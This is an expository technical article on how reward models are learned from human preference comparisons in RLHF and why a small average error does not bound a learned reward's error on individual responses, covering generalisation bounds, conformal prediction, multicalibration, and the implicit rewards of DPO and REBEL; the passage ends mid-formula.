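# Average fitting error and pointwise error in learned reward functions: what in-distribution guarantees establish

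## How a reward function is learned from feedback and then optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as helpfulness, tone or safety. Annotators compare a model's responses. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements by giving each response a numerical score, and a training algorithm then changes the language model until its responses score well. The score is only an estimate of what people want. Statistical guarantees for the score usually concern its average error over responses like those the annotators saw, whereas training pushes the language model towards whichever responses score highest.

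### The pipeline

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. A language model is a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The true reward r*(x, y) is the score a response deserves by the standard the feedback is meant to express. Nobody observes r* directly, so the reward model estimates it with the learned reward r̂(x, y).

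*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the usual pipeline into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses written by people. The resulting model normally serves as the reference policy, π_ref, from which later optimisation starts. Demonstrations are expensive, and for a quality like politeness there is no single correct response to write down, so in the second stage people have the easier task of picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model on these choices. In the third stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring responses more probable.

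Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. This choice could reflect a preference for accuracy, caution or longer answers, and only many more comparisons can help the reward model distinguish between these explanations.

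### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the reward difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%. Given a dataset of comparisons, with y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, developers choose the reward function r that minimises the average of

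−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if r scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if r scores it 2 points below. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. If only that last layer is trained, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' feature vectors.

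Comparisons give little information about the size of a large reward difference. With a difference of 5, the worse response wins about 7 times in 1,000, and with a difference of 8, about 3 times in 10,000, so annotators would have to repeat the comparison hundreds of times to tell the two apart. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) rules out arbitrarily large differences by assuming that r* stays within fixed limits.

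The model also assumes that all annotators express the same r* and that preferences are never circular, as they are when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Both assumptions can fail. Liu and colleagues review extensions that give each annotator a reliability parameter or a separate reward function, and note that without such a correction, disagreement among annotators can bias the estimate. When annotators disagree, the meaning of r* is partly a choice, since it could represent an average of everyone's preferences or those of some group. The analysis of fitting error assumes this choice is settled and measures how well r̂ approximates the chosen r*.

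### What comparisons cannot determine

Suppose one adds to the reward a quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

If r′ differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the preference probabilities and the loss don't change. Scores of 3 and 1 for two responses to a prompt predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 101. Because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, no amount of comparison data can distinguish r from r′. The feedback can identify only the difference in reward between such responses. If a reward model gives 7 to a response to one prompt and 4 to a response to another, the comparisons provide no ground for calling the first response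 better.

The free constant c(x) does not affect the choice of policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy under the objective described next. Adding c(x) changes the expected score of every policy on prompt x by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Practitioners often fix the constant by convention, for instance by shifting the scores to average zero on each prompt. The constant must be removed before measuring error, because otherwise a reward model that scores every response to a prompt 100 points too high would appear to have a large error, even though the shift has no effect on the optimal policy.

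### Optimising against the learned reward

The third stage does not simply maximise r̂. It maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with x drawn from the prompts and y from π(·|x).

The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π(·|x),

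and the objective averages this over prompts. If the reference policy gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat. Let the two responses score 1 and 0. The move from 0.5 to 0.9 then raises the expected score by 0.4, which is barely worth the cost at β = 1 and a bad bargain at β = 2.

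According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The most common algorithm for this stage has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update to the policy. To apply the penalty, developers subtract β times the log-ratio of π to π_ref from the reward model's score, and PPO then maximises the result.

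Policies move far from their starting point even with a penalty for doing so. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured a divergence of 27.2 nats from the starting policy after PPO on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so moderate shifts at each token produce a large shift over a whole summary. An average log-ratio of 27 means that a typical summary from the new policy is e²⁷, or roughly 500 billion, times as likely under that policy as under the old one. The reward model therefore has to score a different population of responses from the one it was trained on.

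### Average error, pointwise error and regret

Let μ be the training distribution, meaning the distribution of prompts and responses from which the fitting data come. The average error of a learned reward is its expected squared error under μ, once the best constant for each prompt has come out:

ε = E[ ( r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) − c(x) )² ], with (x, y) drawn from μ.

Suppose a prompt has four equally likely responses with true rewards 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and learned rewards 0.9, 1.0, 0.6 and −0.1. The errors are −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, which average to zero, so c(x) = 0 and ε = 0.025. Song and colleagues argue that a bound on ε in this form, with c(x) left free, is the most one can expect from a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss. One can also state the error in terms of reward differences. If two responses to a prompt are drawn independently from μ, the expected squared error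 of the predicted difference is exactly 2ε, here 0.05.

Pointwise error is the error on one given prompt and response,

e(x, y) = | r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) − c(x) |,

which in the example is 0.2 for the third response. No probability enters this definition. A pointwise guarantee bounds e(x, y) for all prompts and responses at once, including those that μ would practically never produce.

Regret concerns policies. Write V(π) for the expected true reward of a policy, with prompts from the usual source and responses from π. The regret of the policy obtained, π̂, against a comparison policy π_c is

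V(π_c) − V(π̂).

In the example, a policy that always gives the response with the highest learned reward picks the second response, worth 0.9. The best policy picks the first, worth 1.0, so the regret is 0.1. Regret can be measured against the best possible policy or any other policy one would like to match. Definitions vary slightly, in that Song and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from both values before comparing them, so distance from π_ref also lowers a policy's value, while Gao and colleagues compare expected rewards alone.

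### Two fitting steps, two errors

The literature uses "average error" for two different quantities. One is the ε just defined, which measures how well a reward model reproduces human judgement. The other is the regression error in methods that also fit the policy to the reward model's scores.

REBEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, is the clearest case. In each round the algorithm draws two responses y and y′ to a prompt, at least one of them normally from the current policy, and looks up their rewards. It then adjusts the policy by least squares so that

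(1/η) · [ ln( π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) − ln( π_new(y′|x) / π_old(y′|x) ) ] ≈ r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′),

where η is a step size. The left-hand side treats the change in the policy's log-probabilities as a prediction of the reward difference. Say the reward model gives the two responses 1.5 and 0.5, and η = 1. The new policy should then raise the log-odds of y over y′ by 1; if it manages only 0.8, the squared error on this pair is 0.04. Gao and colleagues assume that the expected squared error is small in every round and derive a regret bound from that assumption.

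The reward in their analysis is whatever function the algorithm uses, which may be a fixed metric or, as in their language experiments, a learned model r̂. With a learned model, a small regression error means that the policy closely fits r̂, including its mistakes, and the regret bound applies to regret measured by r̂. Conclusions about r* also require a bound on the error of r̂ relative to r*. For any pair, the reward difference implied by the policy differs from the true difference by the sum of two errors: the policy's error relative to r̂ and r̂'s error relative to r*. If these have root-mean-square sizes of 0.2 and 0.1 on the same distribution of pairs, the root-mean-square size of the total error is at most 0.3.

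The same-distribution condition is hard to meet because annotators in the standard pipeline judge a fixed set of responses once, while REBEL keeps drawing new ones from a policy that changes each round. The remedies also differ. Getting more regression data for the policy requires only further calls to the reward model, but bringing r̂ closer to r* requires someone to supply more or better judgements.

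| Method | What learns from the comparisons | What learns from the reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | a separate reward model | the policy, through updates that raise its expected score, without a regression onto reward differences |
| REBEL with a learned reward | a separate reward model | the policy, by least squares on reward differences |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | the policy itself | nothing, since there is no separate reward model |

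Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which merges reward learning and policy optimisation into one step by computing a reward estimate from the policy's probabilities. Its only fitting error is between the policy and the human judgements.

### Where learned rewards remain in use

For mathematics and code, developers can often do without a reward model, because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Liu and colleagues regard such verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, since these checks do not measure helpfulness, safety or tone. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used both, for example. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness judgements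 came from an earlier DeepSeek model, so the helpfulness r̂ approximates human preferences only indirectly, through that model's. DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards in the reasoning stage and added the learned rewards later, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same questions from many subjects, once with an answer checker and once with a reward model. Mathematics scores stayed within 1.5 points, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 35.1% to 47.8% with the reward model. A language model judged the responses, so part of the gain may reflect preferences it shares with the reward model.

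The form of the learned reward is changing. The developers of the open model Step 3.5 Flash use rule-based checkers for logic and code. For tasks without a checkable answer, they use a generative reward model, which is a language model that judges responses in text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives this reward model's training loss as a log-sigmoid loss on preference pairs, similar to the one above. For such tasks, DeepSeek has since dropped reward models that output only a number. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy network itself grades responses using rubrics (lists of explicit criteria) and a small set of human annotations. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the quality of the grader, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Such a grader is still an r̂ with its own errors, and the policy still moves towards responses it scores highly.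 If the average error of such a score is small, what can we conclude about a single response and about the optimised policy?

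## Why a small average error does not bound the error on a single response

If the average error is small, the learned reward is close to the true reward for most responses that the training distribution μ produces. But its error on any one response can still be as large as the reward scale allows. Guarantees for single responses require further assumptions, which open-ended text rarely meets.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

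A reward model can fit its training comparisons well and do badly on new ones. A generalisation bound limits the gap. Suppose developers choose a reward function from a class of N candidates, using n independent comparisons and a loss between 0 and 1. Write L̂(r) for the average loss of a reward function r on this sample and L(r) for its expected loss on a fresh comparison from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every r in the class satisfies

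L(r) ≤ L̂(r) + √( ln(N/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof starts with a single reward function r fixed in advance. Its sample loss is an average of n independent numbers, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that it falls more than t below L(r) is at most e^(−2nt²). But developers choose r after seeing the sample, and the candidate they choose may have had a low sample loss by luck. Summing the bound over all N candidates accounts for this, and setting N · e^(−2nt²) equal to δ gives the formula. With a million candidates, 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.009. The confidence level applies to the draw of the sample, so up to one sample in twenty may be too unrepresentative for the bound to hold, and developers cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

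Classes of neural networks or linear models contain infinitely many candidates, so ln N can't measure their size. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead counts the narrow brackets needed to enclose every member of the class, where a bracket is a pair of functions that bound a reward function's preference probabilities from below and above. For rewards that are linear in d features, the logarithm of this count grows roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues give the matching rate for least squares. If the target is linear in the features, the average squared error typically shrinks like d/n, so 1,000 features and 100,000 examples give an error of order 0.01.

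Training a reward model minimises the log loss, but a bound on that loss is not itself a bound on ε. Even r* has a positive log loss, because annotators' choices are partly random. When two responses deserve the same score, no model can achieve an average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. The relevant quantity is the model's excess loss over that of r*. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an expected excess of κ implies ε ≤ 6.5κ. This follows because the excess is at least twice the squared error in the preference probability, and in this range an error in the reward difference shifts that probability by at least 0.197 times as much. Developers cannot measure the excess directly, because they do not know the loss of r*. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, likewise note that preference labels do not normally reveal a reward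 model's mean squared error against r*.

Both sides of the bound are averages. L̂(r) weights each of the n comparisons by 1/n, and L(r) weights each possible comparison by its probability under the training distribution. A response that appears once in a million draws therefore has almost no influence on either. The phrase "every r in the class" refers to every reward function, not every response.

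Bounds for whole RLHF pipelines also concern averages. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study policies trained on n prompts with access to the true reward. Under a condition on the features, they prove that with high probability the gap between the policy's value and the best achievable value is at most of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. That value is an expectation over prompts, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still fail badly on a rare prompt. Tang and colleagues bound the error in estimating a policy's value from n prompts with K sampled responses each. One term of their bound shrinks only as n grows, so extra responses per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts.

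### A reward model that is wrong on 0.1% of responses

Suppose that, for every prompt, 99.9% of the probability under μ lies on ordinary responses, with a true and a learned reward of 0.5. The other 0.1% lies on a flawed set, which might consist of confident answers that cite invented sources. Flawed responses have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 1. The average squared error is

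ε = 0.999 × 0² + 0.001 × 1² = 0.001,

and the error on each flawed response is 1, the largest possible on this scale. (Removing the best constant for each prompt, which is 0.001, lowers ε to 0.000999 and the error on flawed responses to 0.999. The calculations below ignore this.)

A different reward model could score half of all responses 0.032 too high and the other half 0.032 too low. It would have the same ε but no serious error on any response, so ε alone cannot distinguish the two models.

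A test set might not expose the problem either. Among 1,000 random pairs of responses, about two contain a flawed response, and there is a 13.5% chance that none does. When an annotator compares a flawed response with an ordinary one, the true reward difference is 0.5, so under the Bradley–Terry model the annotator prefers the ordinary one only 62% of the time. The reward model predicts 38%. Its accuracy on these pairs is therefore 38%, compared with 62% for a perfect model, but the pairs are so rare that overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. That drop is much smaller than the standard error on 1,000 comparisons, which is about 1.6 points.

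Theorists assume different kinds of accuracy. Gao and colleagues note that some earlier analyses assume a regression that is accurate everywhere, which they consider far more than supervised learning can normally guarantee. Their own regret bound assumes only a small average error ε, and they add that the fitted predictor will almost certainly not be accurate at every point. Tang and colleagues also assume only a bounded mean squared error under the training distribution, and they state that this does not make the reward model accurate everywhere.

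### What Markov's inequality gives

A small ε does limit how common large errors can be. Responses with an error of at least t each contribute at least t² to the average squared error, weighted by their probability, so

P( e(x, y) ≥ t ) ≤ ε / t², with (x, y) drawn from μ.

This is Markov's inequality applied to the squared error. With ε = 0.001, errors of 0.5 or more have probability at most 0.4%; in the example, their actual probability is 0.1%. For errors of 1 or more, the bound is 0.1%, and it cannot be improved without further information. For errors of 0.1 or more, the bound is 10%, and below about 0.03 it exceeds 100%, which is uninformative.

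For a response drawn at random from μ, one can therefore bet that the score is off by less than 0.5 and expect to lose at most 4 times in 1,000. The bet gets worse if there is any special reason for looking at this response. Suppose it belongs to a group that makes up a fraction q of μ, such as answers about a rare disease. All the large errors might fall inside that group, so the bound for its members rises to

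ε / (q · t²).

For a group with 1% of the probability, the 0.4% bound becomes 40%. For a group with 0.1%, it becomes 400%, and the flawed set shows that every member of such a group can have a large error. The same reasoning applies to responses that optimisation selects for their high scores. The inequality does not identify the bad responses, so a user who sees a score of 1 cannot use the inequality to tell whether that score is wrong.

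### When every response has a minimum probability

The simplest way to exclude rare mistakes is to assume that there are no rare responses. If μ gives every prompt–response pair a probability of at least p_min, each pair contributes at least p_min · e(x, y)² to ε, and so

e(x, y) ≤ √( ε / p_min ) for every prompt and response.

A system that chooses among ten stock replies can meet this condition. If each reply has a probability of at least 5% on a given prompt and the average squared error on that prompt is 0.001, no score is off by more than about 0.14.

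With comparison data, the error on a single response also depends on which options were compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat a list of separate options as a special case of their theory and use a graph that joins the options that were compared. If the graph is connected, the data constrain every reward difference, including those between options that nobody compared directly. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, the difference between A and C is undetermined.

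Free text falls far short of the condition. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. To guarantee an error below 0.1 on that response in this way, ε would have to be below 10⁻³². Nearly every response of substantial length will never appear in the training data, so a guarantee for it must rely on annotators' judgments of other responses.

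### Smooth rewards

One way to draw on other responses is to assume that similar responses have similar errors. Represent responses as points in a d-dimensional space, such as the space of a reward model's internal features, and suppose that the error changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose also that μ covers the space evenly enough for any ball of radius s to have a probability of at least k · s^d. If the error is E at some point, it is still at least E/2 everywhere within a distance of E/(2L). Responses in this ball contribute at least

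(E/2)² · k · (E/(2L))^d

to the average. This contribution cannot exceed ε, and solving for E gives

E ≤ K · ε^(1/(d+2)),

where K depends on L, k and d. In a space of many dimensions, a small ball holds only a tiny share of the probability, so a large local error barely changes the average. The following values set K to 1.

| Dimension d | Largest possible error when ε = 0.0001 | ε needed for a largest error of 0.1 |
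|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 0.46 | 10⁻¹² |
| 100 | 0.91 | 10⁻¹⁰² |

For d = 100, the bound allows errors as large as 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is practically useless. With realistic constants it would be even weaker, because K tends to grow with d.

For a response in a densely sampled region, smoothness supports a better bound. If the ball of radius s around it has probability q, the average squared error inside the ball is at most ε/q, so at least one point in the ball has an error no larger than √(ε/q). The error at the centre is then at most

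√( ε / q ) + L · s.

With ε = 0.0001 and q = 1%, the first term is 0.1. There may thus be some reason to trust the learned reward for a light paraphrase of an answer that annotators saw many times, but the bound is not useful for an answer unlike any in the data.

It is doubtful that rewards for text are smooth. Inserting "not" into advice about a medicine, or changing one digit in a calculation, can turn a good answer into a bad one while barely changing its position in feature space. Developers can test how abruptly r̂ changes by rescoring edited responses. But the smoothness assumption also covers r*, and testing that requires human judgements of the edited responses.

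### Linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), which holds when developers train only the last layer of the reward model. An error in θ then affects all responses systematically, and one can calculate how far evidence about some responses carries over to others.

Let z be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses to the same prompt. If θ* is the true weight vector and θ̂ the fitted one, the error in the predicted reward difference is z · (θ̂ − θ*). Let Σ be the average of the matrices zzᵀ over the training comparisons, and let ε_pair be the mean squared error in the predicted reward difference over those comparisons, which equals (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any new pair satisfies

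| z · (θ̂ − θ*) | ≤ √ε_pair · √( zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z ).

The last factor measures how poorly the data cover the direction z. Suppose there are two features, one for tone and one for invented sources. The responses in every training pair differ by 1 in tone, but only one pair in 10,000 also differs by 1 in invented sources, and the signs of the two differences are independent. Then Σ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.0001. If ε_pair = 0.0001, the error for a new pair that differs by 1 only in tone is at most 0.01, but the error for a pair that differs by 1 only in invented sources can be as large as 1.

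Unlike Markov's inequality, this bound identifies which predictions are doubtful. Developers can compute zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z for any new pair without knowing r*, and distrust the prediction when this value is large. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a slightly modified version of it to choose which pairs to send to annotators next.

They also bound the fitting error itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, and provided the comparisons span all directions, √ε_pair is at most a constant times

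√( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ).

Here γ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the largest reward difference that the assumptions allow. It is 0.197 if that difference is 1 and 0.0066 if it is 5. Raising the maximum difference from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same bound by about 870, because comparisons provide little information about large differences.

The bound covers only reward differences, since comparisons leave the constant for each prompt undetermined. Comparisons can also leave individual weights undetermined. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference between the vectors is (0, 1), so comparing the responses provides information only about the second weight.

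However large the sample, the average error can be small while the error stays large in a direction the data cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which picking the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons the fit uses. Li and colleagues study a setting where the true rewards are available without noise. If the prompts make the features vary in every direction, a large enough sample identifies θ* exactly, so the predicted reward difference is correct for every pair. Their sufficient sample size is large even for small problems. With 10 features, feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, a variance of at least 0.05 in every direction and 95% confidence, it is about 7 million prompts.

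Li and colleagues regard complete coverage as unrealistic, because limited prompt diversity keeps the features close to a lower-dimensional surface. They instead assume that the part of any feature vector outside the covered directions shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. This must hold for every prompt and every response, so the analysis assumes that none is badly covered.

All of this assumes that r* is linear in the features. If two responses have the same features but true rewards that differ by 0.8, they receive the same score, and the error is at least 0.4 on one of them. If a network's features do not encode whether a cited source exists, this error can occur on a response whose features lie in the middle of the training data, where zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z is small.

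### Prediction intervals without assumptions

One could attach an error bar to each score, wide where the model is unreliable, instead of assuming something about the reward. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies how far this can work when nothing is known about the distribution. In its example, a doctor gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. If the ranges have 95% marginal coverage, they are right for 95% of patients on average, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Conditional coverage requires the ranges to be right for 95% of patients with any given set of characteristics.

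Marginal coverage is easy to obtain. Split conformal prediction fits a model on half of the data, measures its absolute errors on the other half, and uses roughly the 95th percentile of those errors as the half-width of every interval. This works for any model and any data distribution, as long as new cases come from that same distribution.

Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that a method which guarantees conditional coverage for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point with zero probability. Barber and colleagues explain that this happens because, without smoothness, we cannot rule out a sudden jump in the outcome at exactly that point. According to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), other work has established similar limits for inference on the conditional mean and median. A true reward is often a conditional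 mean or median, for example the average rating that annotators would give a response.

Barber and colleagues ask whether a method can meet a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to make intervals that miss at most 0.05 · δ of all cases. They then cannot miss more than 5% of any such group, even if every miss falls inside it. For groups that make up at least 10% of the population, this means 99.5% coverage overall. The main theorem shows that no method that works for all distributions can do essentially better in average interval length.

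In the 0.1% example, the crude method needs 99.995% coverage. Suppose raters could report the true reward of each held-out response without noise. At 95% coverage, the conformal half-width would be 0 because nearly all held-out errors are 0, and the intervals would contain the true reward for every response except the flawed ones. At 99.995%, the method needs at least 19,999 held-out ratings to produce a finite interval. The half-width would then almost certainly be 1, so every interval would cover the whole reward scale.

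Strictly, the theorem applies only to distributions in which no single point has positive probability. Text is discrete, so a single response can have positive probability, but this matters little in practice because a particular long response almost never appears twice in a sample.

Stronger guarantees are possible if we name the groups in advance or restrict them to simple shapes. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction so that each interval is wide enough for every sufficiently large group that contains the case. Whether the intervals remain informative depends on the VC dimension of the family of groups, which is the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way (d + 1 for balls in d dimensions). The method comes close to the best intervals of its kind if the VC dimension is at most a constant times δn / ln²(n), where n is the number of held-out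 cases. With a million held-out ratings and δ = 0.001, this ratio is about 5. For groups as small as the flawed set, the guarantee therefore covers only very simple families, unless the unspecified constant is large.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration also gives guarantees for groups, but it limits the bias of predictions and does not produce intervals. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent discrimination by algorithms that predict, for instance, whether someone will repay a loan. A predictor is calibrated on a group if, among members who receive a prediction v, the average true probability is close to v. It is α-multicalibrated if it is calibrated to within α on every group in a chosen family. The groups may overlap, and the family might contain every group that a small decision tree can identify.

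For preference data, an individual is a prompt with two responses in a given order, and the event is that the annotator prefers the first. In the 0.1% example, the reward model predicts a 62% probability for pairs with a flawed response first and an ordinary one second, while the true probability is 38%. This 24-point gap violates multicalibration at α = 0.1 if the family contains the group of pairs with exactly one flawed response. If no test in the family can separate these pairs from the rest, the guarantee may not rule out the error. Calibration over all pairs can hold despite the error, since these predictions concern only 0.1% of pairs and the formal definition exempts a small fraction of cases.

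Hébert-Johnson and colleagues construct a multicalibrated predictor by repeated correction. The algorithm looks for a group and a prediction value for which the average is off, shifts those predictions, and continues until it finds no violation. Their bound on the number of labelled examples grows with

ln|C| / ( α^(11/2) · γ^(3/2) ),

where |C| is the number of groups in the family and γ is the share of the population in the smallest one. Adding groups is therefore cheap in data, and protecting small groups is expensive. With a million groups, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.002, the share of pairs with exactly one flawed response, the expression comes to about 50 billion. This is an upper bound with its constant set to 1, so far fewer comparisons may be enough in practice. Computing time is a separate obstacle. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a running time that grows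 as some power of |C| in the worst case.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make any existing predictor multicalibrated while adding less than 6α to its mean squared error, and that large corrections improve accuracy. But 6α is still large compared with the errors discussed here. Keeping it below 0.001 would require an α of about 0.00017, and the sample needed would then be extremely large.

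Even perfect multicalibration leaves errors within groups. Suppose annotators would prefer the first response with probability 90% in half of a group's pairs and 10% in the other half, and no test in the family can distinguish the halves. A predictor that assigns 50% to every pair is calibrated on the group but wrong by 40 points on each one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues considered requiring accuracy on every possible subgroup but rejected it because it would require perfect predictions, which a small sample cannot support. Predictions can also be right on average in each of two groups and wrong on average where they overlap, unless the family includes the overlap as a group. A multicalibrated prediction can therefore be trusted for a single pair only as far as that pair resembles the others with the same prediction in one of its groups.

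## How a policy acts as a reward predictor, and what its class can represent

A policy trained on feedback contains an estimate of the reward. Anyone with this policy and the reference policy can compute the estimate from their probabilities, without a separate reward model. DPO and REBEL fit the estimate directly, so the policy becomes a reward predictor with an average error and pointwise errors. The smallest achievable average error depends partly on the policy class, the set of policies that a given architecture and training method can produce.

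### From an optimal policy to a reward estimate

The derivation starts from the penalised objective, E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). For a given prompt, define the policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · ln( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x).

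Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only if π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy. The term β · ln Z(x) depends on the prompt alone and cancels between two responses to the same prompt:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β · [ ln( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − ln( π_r(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) ].

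The quantity β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward of the policy π.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Their implicit rewards are ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and ln(0.269/0.5) = −0.62, which differ by exactly 1. Each is lower than the true reward by β · ln Z(x) = 0.62. At β = 0.5 the optimal probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, and the implicit rewards again differ by 1.

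The formula also defines an implicit reward for any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy, and the policy is optimal for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Their theorem covers all possible policies, including those that a given network cannot produce.

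An implicit reward compares a response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference, so the response with the higher reward is not necessarily the one the policy is more likely to produce. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response 2% probability and a bad one 20%, and training changes these to 3% and 15%. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward favours the good response by 0.1 · ln 2, or about 0.07, although the bad response is still five times as likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that both responses can lose probability while their ratio shifts towards the better one.

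### How DPO and REBEL fit the implicit reward

DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

−ln σ( β · ln( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β · ln( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ).

Training normally starts at π = π_ref, where all implicit rewards are zero and each pair adds ln 2 to the loss. A gradient step then raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. The step is weighted by the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when the implicit reward of y⁺ is 2 points higher than that of y⁻, and 0.88 when it is 2 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without the weight.

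REBEL's least-squares regression applies the same identity in every round, with the current policy in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β. If the fit had no error on any pair, the new policy would be proportional to π_old · exp(η · r̂), and after T such rounds it would be proportional to π_ref · exp(ηT · r̂). Without an added penalty, ten exact rounds with η = 1 therefore move the policy as far from π_ref as a single optimisation with β = 0.1.

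The two losses use different information, since a comparison records only which response won, while a difference in scores also includes the margin. Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with a version of DPO that samples new responses in the same way but uses only the sign of the score difference. On Reddit summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge, the win rate against human-written references was 70.2% for REBEL and 63.1% for the DPO version. The two trained policies were similarly far from the starting policy, at 29.0 and 28.1 nats.

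Margins can also come from ratings of the responses. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add a squared error to the DPO loss, so that the implicit reward difference must both predict the winner and match the rating gap. The error term in the DPO guarantee they quote is proportional to

R² · e^(4R) · ln(|Π|/δ) / N,

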